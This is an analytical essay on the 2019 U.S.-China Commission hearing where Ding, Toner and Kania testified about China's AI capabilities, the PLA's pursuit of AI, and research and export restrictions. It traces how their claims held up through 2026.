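# Helen Toner, Jeffrey Ding and Elsa Kania at the 2019 US-China Commission hearing on China's AI

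## The hearing of June 7, 2019 and the question it asked

On June 7, 2019, the researchers Jeffrey Ding, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania testified about China's artificial intelligence before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how economic ties with China affect American security. In popular accounts at the time, China was about to overtake the United States in AI. The commissioners wanted to know whether this was true and what Congress should do about it.

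Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000. It has twelve members. According to the Commission's *About Us* page, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three, so each party picks six. The Commission's governing statute, which its *Charter* reproduces, requires a report to Congress by December 1 each year, with recommendations for Congress, the president or both. The Commission may hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and ask the Defense Department or the CIA for information. It cannot make law, change an export rule or block an investment, and its recommendations take effect only if Congress or the executive branch acts on them.

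### The panel and its witnesses

The hearing was the Commission's fifth for its 2019 annual report, and AI was the subject of one of its three panels. The official agenda, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), lists the AI panel first, from 9:35 to 11:05 in a Senate office building, followed by panels on new materials and new energy.

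Each witness submitted a written statement before the hearing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), the full record, includes them all. Ding's and Toner's statements are about ten pages each, and Kania's is more than fifty, with some 300 notes. The commissioners had read the statements, so the vice chairman, Robin Cleveland, asked the witnesses to summarize them in seven minutes each and leave the rest of the time for questions. Eight commissioners asked questions. When Kania said she disagreed with Toner about the role of AI in China's repression in Xinjiang, Cleveland moved the panel along, and Kania made her point only in the last few minutes. Cleveland did not get to her own questions and said she would send them in writing.

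Ding was the China lead at the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was still working on his doctorate. His weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI had more than 4,000 subscribers. Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University had founded that January and which had not yet published any research. She had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, then spent nine months in Beijing studying the Chinese AI scene as an affiliate of Ding's center at Oxford. Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and also a research fellow at CSET. She was the only one of the three who mainly studied the Chinese military, and she had testified to the Commission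 about it in 2017.

The three knew each other's work well. Ding and Toner had written a 2018 essay for *Foreign Affairs* with Remco Zwetsloot, arguing against treating AI as an arms race. In its notice of the hearing, CSET claimed all three witnesses as its own, although Ding appeared for Oxford. Because the witnesses were not independent of one another, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence, and their disagreements are probably more informative.

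### The co-chairs' premise

Cleveland and Commissioner Thea Lee co-chaired the hearing, and both opened with a warning. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Thea Lee*, Lee (2019) said that continued American leadership in technology was "not guaranteed" and that China's systematic efforts to gain a decisive advantage were a significant threat. She partly blamed a lack of US government support and American companies that had moved key stages of production abroad.

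Lee introduced all three of the day's subjects, but most of her evidence was about batteries and nuclear reactors, where she could point to supply chains, acquisitions and construction. On AI, she cited China's plan to lead the world by 2030 and said China was already applying AI in ways that challenged American interests and values. Neither showed how good China was at AI, which Ding tried to assess in his testimony.

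Cleveland (2019), in *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland*, discussed military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking civilian companies, universities and research to its military. She said the policy aimed to make China less dependent on foreign technology, prepare the civilian economy for rapid mobilization, and build strength in cyber and information warfare. It was part of each of China's major industrial plans, and President Xi Jinping had personally chaired the body that coordinated it since 2017. She worried that American universities and companies could become "unwitting partners" in the policy.

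For example, an American university and a Chinese one might work together on recognizing objects in satellite images. The Americans would see this as ordinary computer science, done with civilian colleagues and published openly. But if the Chinese military has ready access to civilian laboratories, it can use the same method to find targets, without the Americans ever having dealt with a soldier. Cleveland named no university or company to which this had happened, so her statement described a risk without establishing how common it was.

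It was also unclear how well the channel worked. Commissioner Andreas Borgeas, at his first hearing, spoke of a "seamless synergy" between the commercial, military and civic uses of AI in China. Kania, who took the policy more seriously than anyone else on the panel, corrected him, saying the system was not seamless yet. She said that Xi's need to head the commission himself was a sign of inertia that only pressure from the top could overcome. Cleveland had cited the same fact as a sign of how far the policy had deepened, and both readings could be right. Kania added that military-civil fusion was in some respects modeled on the United States, including its long-standing ties between defense, industry and academia, and the prize contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

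### The 2017 AI plan and the talk of a Chinese lead

Both co-chairs mentioned the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released in July 2017. Kania was one of the four people who translated it into English within two weeks (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). The State Council set goals for three dates, each with a target for the size of the AI industry and a larger one for related industries. The dollar figures below are Ding's conversions.

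| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world-leading level in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

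In its plan, the State Council also listed national defense among the fields where it wanted AI in wide use by 2025. It called for civilian and military researchers to share resources and adapt each other's results, a policy also translated as "military-civil fusion."

The State Council's plan is an odd document to cite as proof that China was ahead, because in it the State Council conceded that China still trailed the developed countries. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, it said China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. The plan does show intent, and it prompted many officials to act. Ding reported that 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments issued their own AI plans within about a year, and that their combined targets for 2020 came to nearly three times the national one. This might reflect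 real momentum, or it might reflect local officials promising what Beijing wanted to hear. Ding noted that earlier local efforts in robotics had duplicated projects and wasted money.

In the United States, the plan contributed to a wider narrative that China would take the lead in AI. Ding built his testimony as a reply to that claim. He cited *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google in China, as one of the works that had "hyped" China as a power poised to overtake the United States.

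### Tariffs, Huawei and Project Maven

The hearing also took place during a trade fight. On May 10, four weeks earlier, the United States had raised its tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent, as Lawfare reported at the time. Beijing promised to retaliate that same day, according to The Express Tribune's *US hikes tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing vows to strike back* (2019).

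The trade dispute spread to technology five days later, on May 15, when the Commerce Department announced that it would put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and American firms may not sell controlled goods to foreign organizations on the list without an export license. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Trade Friction with China Intensifies* also describes an executive order, issued that month, that gave the government power to ban purchases of communications technology from "foreign adversaries". Commerce soon granted a 90-day reprieve for Huawei equipment already in use.

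In 2018 the United States had briefly imposed a similar ban on ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, and the threat of losing American components nearly crippled it, according to Lawfare. Ding quoted a November 2018 speech in which Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Chinese legislators that the country had to stop depending on imported chips and foundational software to avoid a repeat. So by the time of the hearing, the United States was already using export restrictions, and there was already concern that they would push China to build its own supply.

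The other episode on people's minds was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google had signed a contract to supply the tools in September 2017. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, that at least a dozen resigned, and that in June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff the company would let it lapse. The contract expired in March 2019, three months before the hearing.

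For people worried about military-civil fusion, this looked like a bad imbalance, because China's technology companies were at the army's disposal while America's were pulling out of work with theirs. Kania made a similar point, saying that Baidu, and seemingly Alibaba, actively supported the Chinese military in some cases. Toner thought Washington had made too much of one incident. She disputed the claim that Silicon Valley refuses to work with its own government but is happy to work with China, pointing out that Google was working for DARPA on detecting faked video and on chip design, and that Amazon and Microsoft were both bidding for the Pentagon's large cloud contract.

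Later events have mostly supported her view. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although nearly 600 employees signed an open letter objecting. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk.

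### General purpose or dual-use

Much of the argument about what Congress should do depended on what sort of technology AI is. Toner asked the commissioners to stop thinking of it as the latest in a line of dual-use tools. Air Force Times took that view in its report on the panel, tracing the line back to sharpened rocks, which were good for both hunting and fighting.

In her written statement she called AI a general purpose technology, an economics term for a technology that can significantly affect every sector of the economy and society, as electricity and information technology have. A dual-use technology, such as rocketry or nuclear energy, is one that militaries want but that also has civilian applications. Both kinds have military and civilian uses, but in different proportions. Military use is a major part of rocketry but a small part of electricity use, even though no modern army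 could fight without electricity. Controls on rocket technology therefore mostly affect things a government has reason to control, whereas equally broad controls on AI research would mostly affect uses such as translation and medical imaging.

The textbook examples make the line between dual-use and general purpose technologies look sharper than it is. Toner listed biotechnology as a typical dual-use technology, while Ding, on the same panel, spoke of it as something people had once hyped as a new general purpose technology. Calling AI a general purpose technology doesn't settle the policy either. Kania also called it one, and was concerned that because AI improves so many different weapons a little at a time, neither side can easily tell how strong the other has become, and each may assume the worst. For Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler, the distinction meant that the government had to decide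 which general uses led to applications whose spread it wanted to inhibit, and concentrate on those.

Senator James Talent, the first commissioner to ask a question, said that the openness of American research was a tremendous strength and that Beijing had a definite plan to take advantage of it. He asked how the United States could protect both that openness and its technology.

Ding's main claim was that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI, and that people believed it was largely because they used the word "AI" too loosely to compare anything. Toner's was that broad restrictions on AI research would slow American laboratories and drive away the foreign talent they depend on, weakening the lead the restrictions were supposed to protect. Kania's was that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was pursuing AI seriously enough that it might offset, or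 even surpass, American military power in the coming years or decades.

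## How strong China was in AI, according to Ding and Kania

In his statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding said that people use "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, which he called the "AI abstraction problem". It is therefore hard to know what would make "China is ahead in AI" true or false. A country can publish the most papers and still depend on foreign software, or be excellent at recognizing faces and mediocre at self-driving cars.

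Ding broke down "AI capability" in three ways and compared China and the United States under each. He separated research inputs (money and people) from outputs (papers and patents). He split the value chain into a foundation layer of software and support systems on which everything else is built, a technology layer, and an application layer of finished products. He also looked at subdomains such as computer vision and language processing one at a time.

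### Ding's indicators

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications later refiled in other countries | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| Share of world funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Share of open-source AI software with its main developers there | 13% | 66% |
| Facial recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | Under 150 |
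| Military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned," 2003–2015 | Under 100 | Over 700 |

China led on raw counts. Its patent office received more first filings of AI patents than any other, and Chinese researchers had published more AI papers than Americans every year since 2006. Ding objected that these counts ignore quality. Refiling a patent abroad costs money, so applicants tend to do it only for inventions they think are worth protecting. He also cited an econometric study by Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi, who found that subsidies had inflated Chinese patent counts by more than 20 percent.

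Refiling is an imperfect measure of quality, because the Chinese market is big enough to support a company that sells only there, and such a company has little reason to pay for a Japanese patent. But the citation figures support the same conclusion, and home-market sales can't explain them.

Talent is the clearest example of why the definitions matter. The research arm of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, used a broad definition, close to what Ding called "AI practitioners": people who can apply existing AI packages to a problem. It counted 39,200 in China and 78,700 in the United States, so China had about half as many. Element AI, a Canadian company, counted only people Ding called "AI experts," who often have advanced degrees and can lead original research. It placed 2 percent of them in China and 41 percent in the United States, so China had about a twentieth as many. Someone could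 cite either ratio as the "AI talent gap" and report its source correctly.

Element AI built its count largely from LinkedIn profiles, so it probably missed many researchers in China. But researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing found the same pattern with their own method. They ranked China second in the world for AI talent overall, with about 65 percent of the American total, and sixth for top talent.

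Chinese startups were doing very well in the technology and application layers of the value chain, and in 2017 they raised more money than American startups. The United States led in the foundation layer. Companies whose tools are widely used can hire people who already know those tools, and they have more say over technical standards. Ding took the 66 and 13 percent figures from a Chinese government white paper with contributors from Baidu, Huawei and Peking University. The paper described open-source AI software as an area China had to fight for. A Chinese admission of a Chinese weakness is fairly persuasive, although people asking their government for support also have a reason to emphasize weaknesses.

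China's standing was more mixed across subdomains. It was ahead in facial recognition, helped by a large surveillance system and by data sharing between companies and the police. Chinese companies also had an edge in processing the Chinese language, though Microsoft had made inroads. Ding gave the United States the lead in self-driving cars, most business uses of AI and military applications, where he wrote that American innovation "laps the rest of the world."

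### Problems with the method

Ding did not always follow his own advice. He criticized a 2018 House subcommittee paper for citing China's total research spending as evidence about AI, calling this perhaps one of the clearest examples of the abstraction problem. But to show that American companies outspent Chinese ones on AI, he counted how many of the 20 software and computer services companies with the largest research budgets came from each country (twelve were American and three Chinese). This measure is narrower than the subcommittee's but has the same flaw, because it uses total research budgets, as he said in a footnote. Alphabet's roughly $15 billion, for example, paid for a great deal besides AI.

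Ding also used raw patent counts for facial recognition and military technology, after arguing that raw counts make China look stronger than it is. The military count comes from a dissertation by Jon Schmid at Georgia Tech. Its search terms would include patents for drones flown entirely by remote control but miss patents for software that picks out targets in satellite photos. Ding acknowledged that militaries don't patent their most important systems but, following Schmid, argued that contractors often patent the components. The bigger problem is that the count stops in 2015, before the PLA's push into AI had really begun, so it can't show whether that push was working.

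Ding's claim that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States is a prediction, but most of his figures are for a single year. The main exception is his startup figures, which show China growing quickly, with more than half of all the AI companies ever founded there dating from 2014 to 2016. He relies more on the record of earlier Chinese technology programs to argue that the American lead would last. China's semiconductor fund had spent only a fraction of its planned $150 billion and had not reached the technological frontier, and earlier science "megaprojects" had moved money from good laboratories to politically connected ones. I think that argument is reasonable, but it is a historical judgment that the statistics don't establish.

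### Kania on the PLA

Kania examined what the Chinese military (the PLA) wanted to do with AI and how hard it was trying. PLA writers call today's wars "informatized," meaning that networks and information systems connect the forces. They expect "intelligentized" wars to follow, in which AI helps to find targets, steer weapons and advise commanders. "Intelligentization" is their word for rebuilding the military around these uses of AI, including its weapons, command and organization.

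She dated the change to March 2016, when the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A PLA journal held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions, and by August the military's Joint Staff Department was urging the use of AI in planning and command. In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. That year the PLA's National Defense University revised its main strategy textbook outside the usual cycle, adding a section on military competition in AI.

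Part of the appeal was China's late start. The PLA had fewer old weapons and platforms to maintain, so it might adopt new ones faster than the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's Science and Technology Commission, called this a rare strategic opportunity.

China also backed its statements with money and activity. In 2017 the PLA's Academy of Military Science, which traditionally wrote doctrine, set up a technology institute with centers for AI and unmanned systems. By 2019 the institute had several hundred researchers. Governments across China launched "guidance funds," which mix state money with private venture capital. By some estimates these totaled several hundred billion dollars, though only a smaller part was for AI. One national fund for military-civil fusion began with 30.2 billion yuan ($4.4 billion). From June 2017 a state-owned defense company,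 China Electronics Technology Group, flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 fixed-wing drones. In 2018 the air force ran a swarming contest for 50 teams.

This is strong evidence of intent, good evidence of effort, and weaker evidence that any of it would work in a war. A guidance fund may waste its money, and no enemy is jamming a drone swarm's signals at a demonstration. Kania warned that militaries have an incentive to show off swarms to deter rivals, and sometimes to mislead them.

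Kania also spent several pages on the PLA's weaknesses. It was competing with private companies for scarce AI talent. Its data sat in separate bureaucracies and still needed cleaning and labeling. It had not fully revised its doctrine since 1999 and had been working on a new version since 2004, so she doubted how quickly it could absorb new theories of AI warfare. Rigid hierarchy and low trust could discourage junior officers from experimenting, and political indoctrination took time away from training. The PLA also had no recent combat experience. Kania expected AI to create new kinds of confusion on the battlefield, though some PLA writers thought it would make the battlefield "clear and transparent."

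Two commissioners pressed her on her claim that the PLA wanted to surpass the American military, not just equal it. Michael McDevitt said he had been looking for this "from the lips or pen of Xi Jinping," and asked whether her sources were officials or think tank writers. She named Xi, Liu and the strategy textbook. Kenneth Lewis later asked for a source too, and then for the references in writing. She pointed to a 2014 session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, and to her notes.

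Kania's statement, as printed in the hearing record, quotes Xi urging the military to surpass "the predecessor as latecomers." The separately posted version does not include this quotation. Xi does not name the United States in it. Kania inferred that he meant the United States, which is plausible because PLA writers often use "powerful adversary" to mean the American military. She therefore had good support for an ambition to overtake the leading military, but had to rely on interpretation to identify it as the American one.

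### Did they disagree?

Senator Talent also asked whether Kania and Ding disagreed. Kania had said China was moving quickly in military AI, while Ding had said the United States was far ahead of the rest of the world.

Kania and Ding both said not necessarily. Kania said that she looked at military research, much of which never shows up in patents and papers, and that the answer depended on the time frame. She thought China might have a major advantage in talent in 10 or 20 years. She conceded that many of the projects were new and that she could mostly speak to "the activity and the momentum." Ding deferred to her on the Chinese military. He said he had wanted hard measures that could be compared across countries, since anyone can list achievements and aims on both sides. He added that the United States had an advantage because it had used drones in the field and collected the data.

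Toner then tried to reconcile Ding's and Kania's views. She said that Ding had studied China's current capabilities and Kania its intentions, and that the indicators suggested China had "not yet had significant success." Kania disagreed, saying there was fairly robust evidence of real results, and cited hypersonic weapons, machine learning for satellite imagery, and satellites with AI on board.

I think Kania was right that Toner's summary undersold her evidence, some of which was about working systems. But her examples vary in strength. China's progress in hypersonic weapons shows that its defense industry can build advanced weapons, but it is weak evidence of how much AI contributed to them. The satellite work is more relevant. Her examples don't contradict Ding's claim that the United States was ahead, because she didn't compare them with American systems. The real disagreement was about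 how much weight to give early signs of progress.

### Ding's case against himself

Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked Ding whether he was engaged in special pleading for the West, and what Chinese scholars would say to him. Ding replied that Chinese analysts tended to play down China's strengths and then gave two arguments against his own position.

One was that a change in technology gives latecomers an opening. The leading kind of chip had already shifted from Intel's designs to ARM's and then to Nvidia's graphics processors, and a further shift to chips customized for AI might let new companies in. The other was that he might be paying too much attention to invention. The United States could go on inventing the most important things while China put them to use faster across its economy. If AI is a general purpose technology, this process, called diffusion, may matter more than invention.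 Ding still expected the United States to do well at diffusion, partly because he thought it would take more care to prevent accidents that destroy public trust.

Ding later made the diffusion of technology his main subject. He testified to the Commission again in February 2023, on how China educates its workforce, and to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he argued that China was much worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them, so the usual measures of innovation overstated its power. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he used past industrial revolutions to argue that countries pull ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, which requires a large pool of ordinary engineers.

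This answers his 2019 worry. But if a broad base of engineers matters most, then of the numbers he gave in 2019, Tencent's count of practitioners is more important than Element AI's count of experts, and China was much closer to the United States by Tencent's count.

### The evidence since

Ding's forecast still looked right in 2023. That June, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that Chinese language models trailed American ones and depended heavily on American research and hardware.

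The gap has since become small. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. So the United States still has the best models, but China has the best ones that anyone can download. Ding was right that China was not about to overtake the United States, but the American lead was less comfortable than his figures might have suggested.

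The open-source software that Ding counted in 2019 consisted of tools for building AI systems, such as Google's TensorFlow. Open-weight models are trained systems, so his count didn't include them. A Chinese laboratory can release the best open-weight model after training it with American tools, so Raschka's result doesn't overturn the 66 and 13 percent figures. But it may change what belongs in the foundation layer, since many companies now build their products on downloaded models.

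The citation gap has narrowed too. According to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, China produced 23.2 percent of the world's AI papers in 2023 and received 22.6 percent of the citations, so its papers were cited about as often as the world average. The 2016 figure was calculated differently, so the two can't be compared exactly. American institutions still produced the largest number of the 100 most-cited papers.

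In January 2025, open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek is only one company, but this finding is hard to reconcile with China having 2 percent of the world's AI experts.

*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to the Commission from Kania's think tank, CNAS, said that public information on the PLA fielding specific AI systems "remains sparse." It also said that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy, but that China's commercial drone companies were world-class at swarming and the military could probably adopt their methods quickly. Kania had described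 a similar situation five years earlier, with large ambitions, a lot of experimentation and little proof of use.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies were among the biggest winners, but many contracts went to civilian universities and younger private companies. This supports Kania's view that military-civil fusion would progress despite its inefficiencies. But the contracts don't show whether the products work or whether troops can use them in combat.

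In *Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs* (2021), Kania again described the PLA as driven by both the fear of falling behind the United States and the chance to get ahead of it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Elsa Kania Bio* (2023) lists a forthcoming book by her, *Fighting to Innovate*. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe used the history of electricity to argue that general purpose technologies change militaries broadly but after long delays, and favor militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If they are right, AI will be slow to change the PLA, and the PLA's early programs will matter less than how widely Chinese industry adopts AI.

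## Toner's argument on the AI race and research restrictions

Toner's main concern was that the United States might harm itself in responding to China. In her written statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she said that policymakers who worried about the American lead would naturally want to close off American research, perhaps on the model of nuclear energy or rocketry, but she expected this to backfire.

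Toner argued that because AI is a general purpose technology, a broad restriction on research would fall mostly on harmless work. It would also disrupt a field that relied on openness. Researchers put nearly all their results online for free, and even Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft let their staff publish much of their work. This openness let laboratories build on each other's results, helped people who changed jobs settle in faster, and allowed beginners to teach themselves.

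Toner predicted that limits on sharing and collaboration would slow American laboratories directly and also prompt researchers to leave. Because AI is not mainly a military technology, she argued, even patriotic Americans might see no reason to stay where their work had become harder. Canada and Britain were already recruiting, and Chinese and Russian researchers could go home. These departures would slow the laboratories further, making it harder for them to attract good people.

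Toner illustrated the usual kind of research with China using 40 grants that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had announced in December 2018. Of these, 23 went to Chinese institutions, and the first five in alphabetical order were for rehabilitation, question answering, machine translation, system architecture and separating objects in video footage. She called the typical joint project a marginal improvement on a basic problem. But separating objects in video is also useful for analyzing drone footage, as in Project Maven. Her examples fit her claim that military uses are a small part of the field, but they also show how hard it is to predict which basic research will be useful to the military.

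### The researchers who might leave

According to the National Science Foundation figures Toner cited, 59 percent of computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States were born abroad, as were 51 percent of those with master's degrees. More than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering said they intended to stay after graduating, and nearly that many stayed for five or ten years. Toner wrote that keeping top Chinese researchers out of the United States would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government," which was trying to bring such people home through programs like the Thousand Talents Plan.

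These figures show that the United States depended heavily on foreign researchers, but they are weaker evidence that restrictions would drive those researchers away. The data on students' plans run from 2004 to 2015, before the immigration changes Toner was criticizing, so they can't show how many people would leave a less welcoming country. The data also cover much more than AI.

These figures exclude people who never came to the United States. Zegart and Johnston's study of DeepSeek's largely home-grown staff suggests that this group has become important. In January 2025, Toner told Fortune (2025) that China still had a disadvantage in talent but restrictive American immigration policy was helping it recruit.

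### Theft and Chinese students

Senator Talent feared that Beijing would let the United States develop the foundational technology and then steal it. He asked any witness who wasn't concerned about this to say so, and none did. Toner said she was concerned, but that AI differed from something like rocket fuel. A Chinese researcher who learned the formula for a better fuel in an American laboratory could use it immediately at home. She didn't think AI research usually worked like that.

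Commissioner Lewis asked how many Chinese students and researchers were working on AI in the United States. Toner didn't know, but recalled a figure of around 20 percent for workers in Silicon Valley. "Twenty percent doesn't tell me anything," Lewis said. He asked what the United States gained from having them. Toner replied that they gave their skills to American companies and universities, and that while working in the United States they were not working in China.

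Lewis then asked whether students might take what they learned home and use it against the United States. Toner said this was possible in some specific applications, such as weapons. But she said researchers published almost all interesting advances freely, so it wasn't obvious to her that students would take home anything concrete that they couldn't have found online in China.

This reply fits poorly with the rest of her argument. If losing foreign researchers would badly hurt the United States, then those who go home must take something valuable with them, even if it is experience rather than secrets. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, had made a related point to the House Foreign Affairs Committee a month earlier. She quoted her colleague Justin Sherman, who wrote that collaborating on AI research gives far better insight into a technology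 than reading a paper or downloading code. Toner could answer that this is why the United States should persuade people to stay, but her case would then depend on most of them continuing to do so.

When Commissioner Borgeas asked about students with Chinese state sponsorship, Toner said the United States should probably turn away some applicants with strong ties to institutions of concern. She thought such applicants were a very small minority, and that long delays for everyone else did more harm. Kania noted that, by some estimates, the Chinese military had sent several thousand scientists to study abroad, some of them in AI.

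Toner's premise that AI research is open has aged worst. In 2019 she said that even the big companies published nearly everything of interest. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that leading companies guard their model designs and training methods as trade secrets. Such a secret may be a single sentence long, and researchers often carry it in their heads when they move to another company or country. She also gave examples of theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it developed its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted in an AI-related case under the Economic Espionage Act. He had taken confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips.

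Chinese companies have also copied from American models through "distillation," which means using one model's answers to train another. Toner cited a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had distilled its models using more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. She thought distillation helped China somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason its companies kept up. Distillation can't reproduce a whole model, and she called Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative."

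Senator Talent's fear is therefore better founded now than it was in 2019, at least for the most advanced systems. Toner's advice has changed less than her description of the field. She now wants companies to have clearer legal authority to vet and monitor staff who handle sensitive secrets, but she asked the Senate for "a scalpel," not "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures."

Less than two months later, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a broader restriction, directing Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its advanced models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026). The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of what someone might do with the technology. The government later allowed access again while officials continued to debate export controls and licenses, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) reported. The order was in effect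 too briefly to test Toner's prediction that broad restrictions would drive researchers away.

### Sacks's three tests

Toner borrowed a framework from Sacks for deciding what the government should restrict. Sacks favored a "small yard, high fence," meaning that the government should protect few technologies but protect them aggressively. She proposed greater control over a technology if it passed three tests. Sacks designed the tests for exports, and Toner urged the Commission to apply them to research collaborations too.

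| Test | A published machine learning paper | Advanced chip-making equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it essential to military technology, and not merely usable by a military? | Usually not | Debatable |
| Do only a few experts, in the United States or like-minded countries, know how to make it? | No | Yes |
| Is the United States truly ahead, and do only it and countries with similar export controls develop the technology? | Usually not | Largely, if American allies are counted |

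Toner wrote that the vast majority of AI research met none of the three tests. A published paper on separating objects in video is one example. An army could use the method, but Sacks specifically excluded technology that is only usable by the military. Anyone can read the paper, and researchers in many countries work on the same problem. Control would also come too late, because Sacks said it is "virtually impossible" to stop code from spreading once it is public.

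In her 2019 testimony, Toner did not discuss controls on chips or chipmaking machines, but the machines fit the tests much better. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, so they easily pass the test of scarce knowledge. Whether they pass the third test depends on the Dutch government, since the United States can't keep a Dutch machine out of China just by controlling its own exports. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that China relies on an older type of ASML machine for all its advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch still allow sales of some models to certain Chinese firms for making less advanced chips.

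The first test is the hardest for chip-making equipment to meet, because the same machines make chips for phones and commercial data centers. Sacks did not want to count something as essential just because armies buy commercial products that depend on it, so a strict reading of her framework might leave the equipment uncontrolled.

In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner used a simpler test, asking what the other country would do instead. If the United States refused to sell China light bulbs, China would buy them elsewhere, but it can't easily replace ASML's chipmaking machines or the mostly American software that engineers use to design chips. This test is close to Sacks's second and third tests without the first, and it makes the case for controlling the equipment much clearer. Toner called that case "really solid," but said the government had not enforced these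 controls very rigorously.

She was less sure about controls on the chips themselves. She told 80,000 Hours that their supporters kept changing the goal, first from limiting military uses and human rights abuses to stopping China from building very advanced AI. By 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, was defining victory as selling more chips than China, a goal that favors exporting chips rather than withholding them as the earlier goals did.

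Even so, Toner opposed lifting the chip controls. She told Fortune in January 2025 that it was an "open question" whether they had been wise, but that revoking them would be a "huge victory" for China. The controls had already put China on alert and given suppliers around the world a reason to avoid American parts, a consequence Samm Sacks had warned about in 2019. Lifting the controls wouldn't undo that damage and would give up whatever benefit they still brought.

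### Data and software platforms

Toner also rejected the popular saying that "data is the new oil," which suggests that China's huge online population gives it a natural advantage in AI. Kania agreed that this was too simple, because the value of data depends on the application. Hospital records, for example, would not help train a self-driving car to respond to a falling branch.

Ding gave two more reasons for doubt. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, got millions of miles of its driving data from simulations, so computing power can sometimes substitute for data from a large population. American researchers also often had access to Chinese health data through university partnerships. Commissioner Wessel pointed out that the Chinese government controlled how those researchers could use the data, and Ding agreed.

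Chinese companies were not completely free to use personal data either. Toner described Chinese consumers' growing concern about privacy and a national standard, in effect since May 2018, that drew heavily on European privacy rules but was meant to be friendlier to business. But she shared Wessel's worry about stolen American data and said it would be hard for the United States to invest too much in defending its computer systems.

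Toner's main example of an advantage that China couldn't simply take was software. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch were by far the most widely used platforms for building AI. Anyone could download them, but the more people used them, the stronger Google and Facebook became. Toner went too far when she said researchers elsewhere could not turn these platforms to their own benefit. A Chinese company can build a product with PyTorch just as an American one can, although doing so doesn't give it Facebook's advantage of supplying the tools that AI developers already know.

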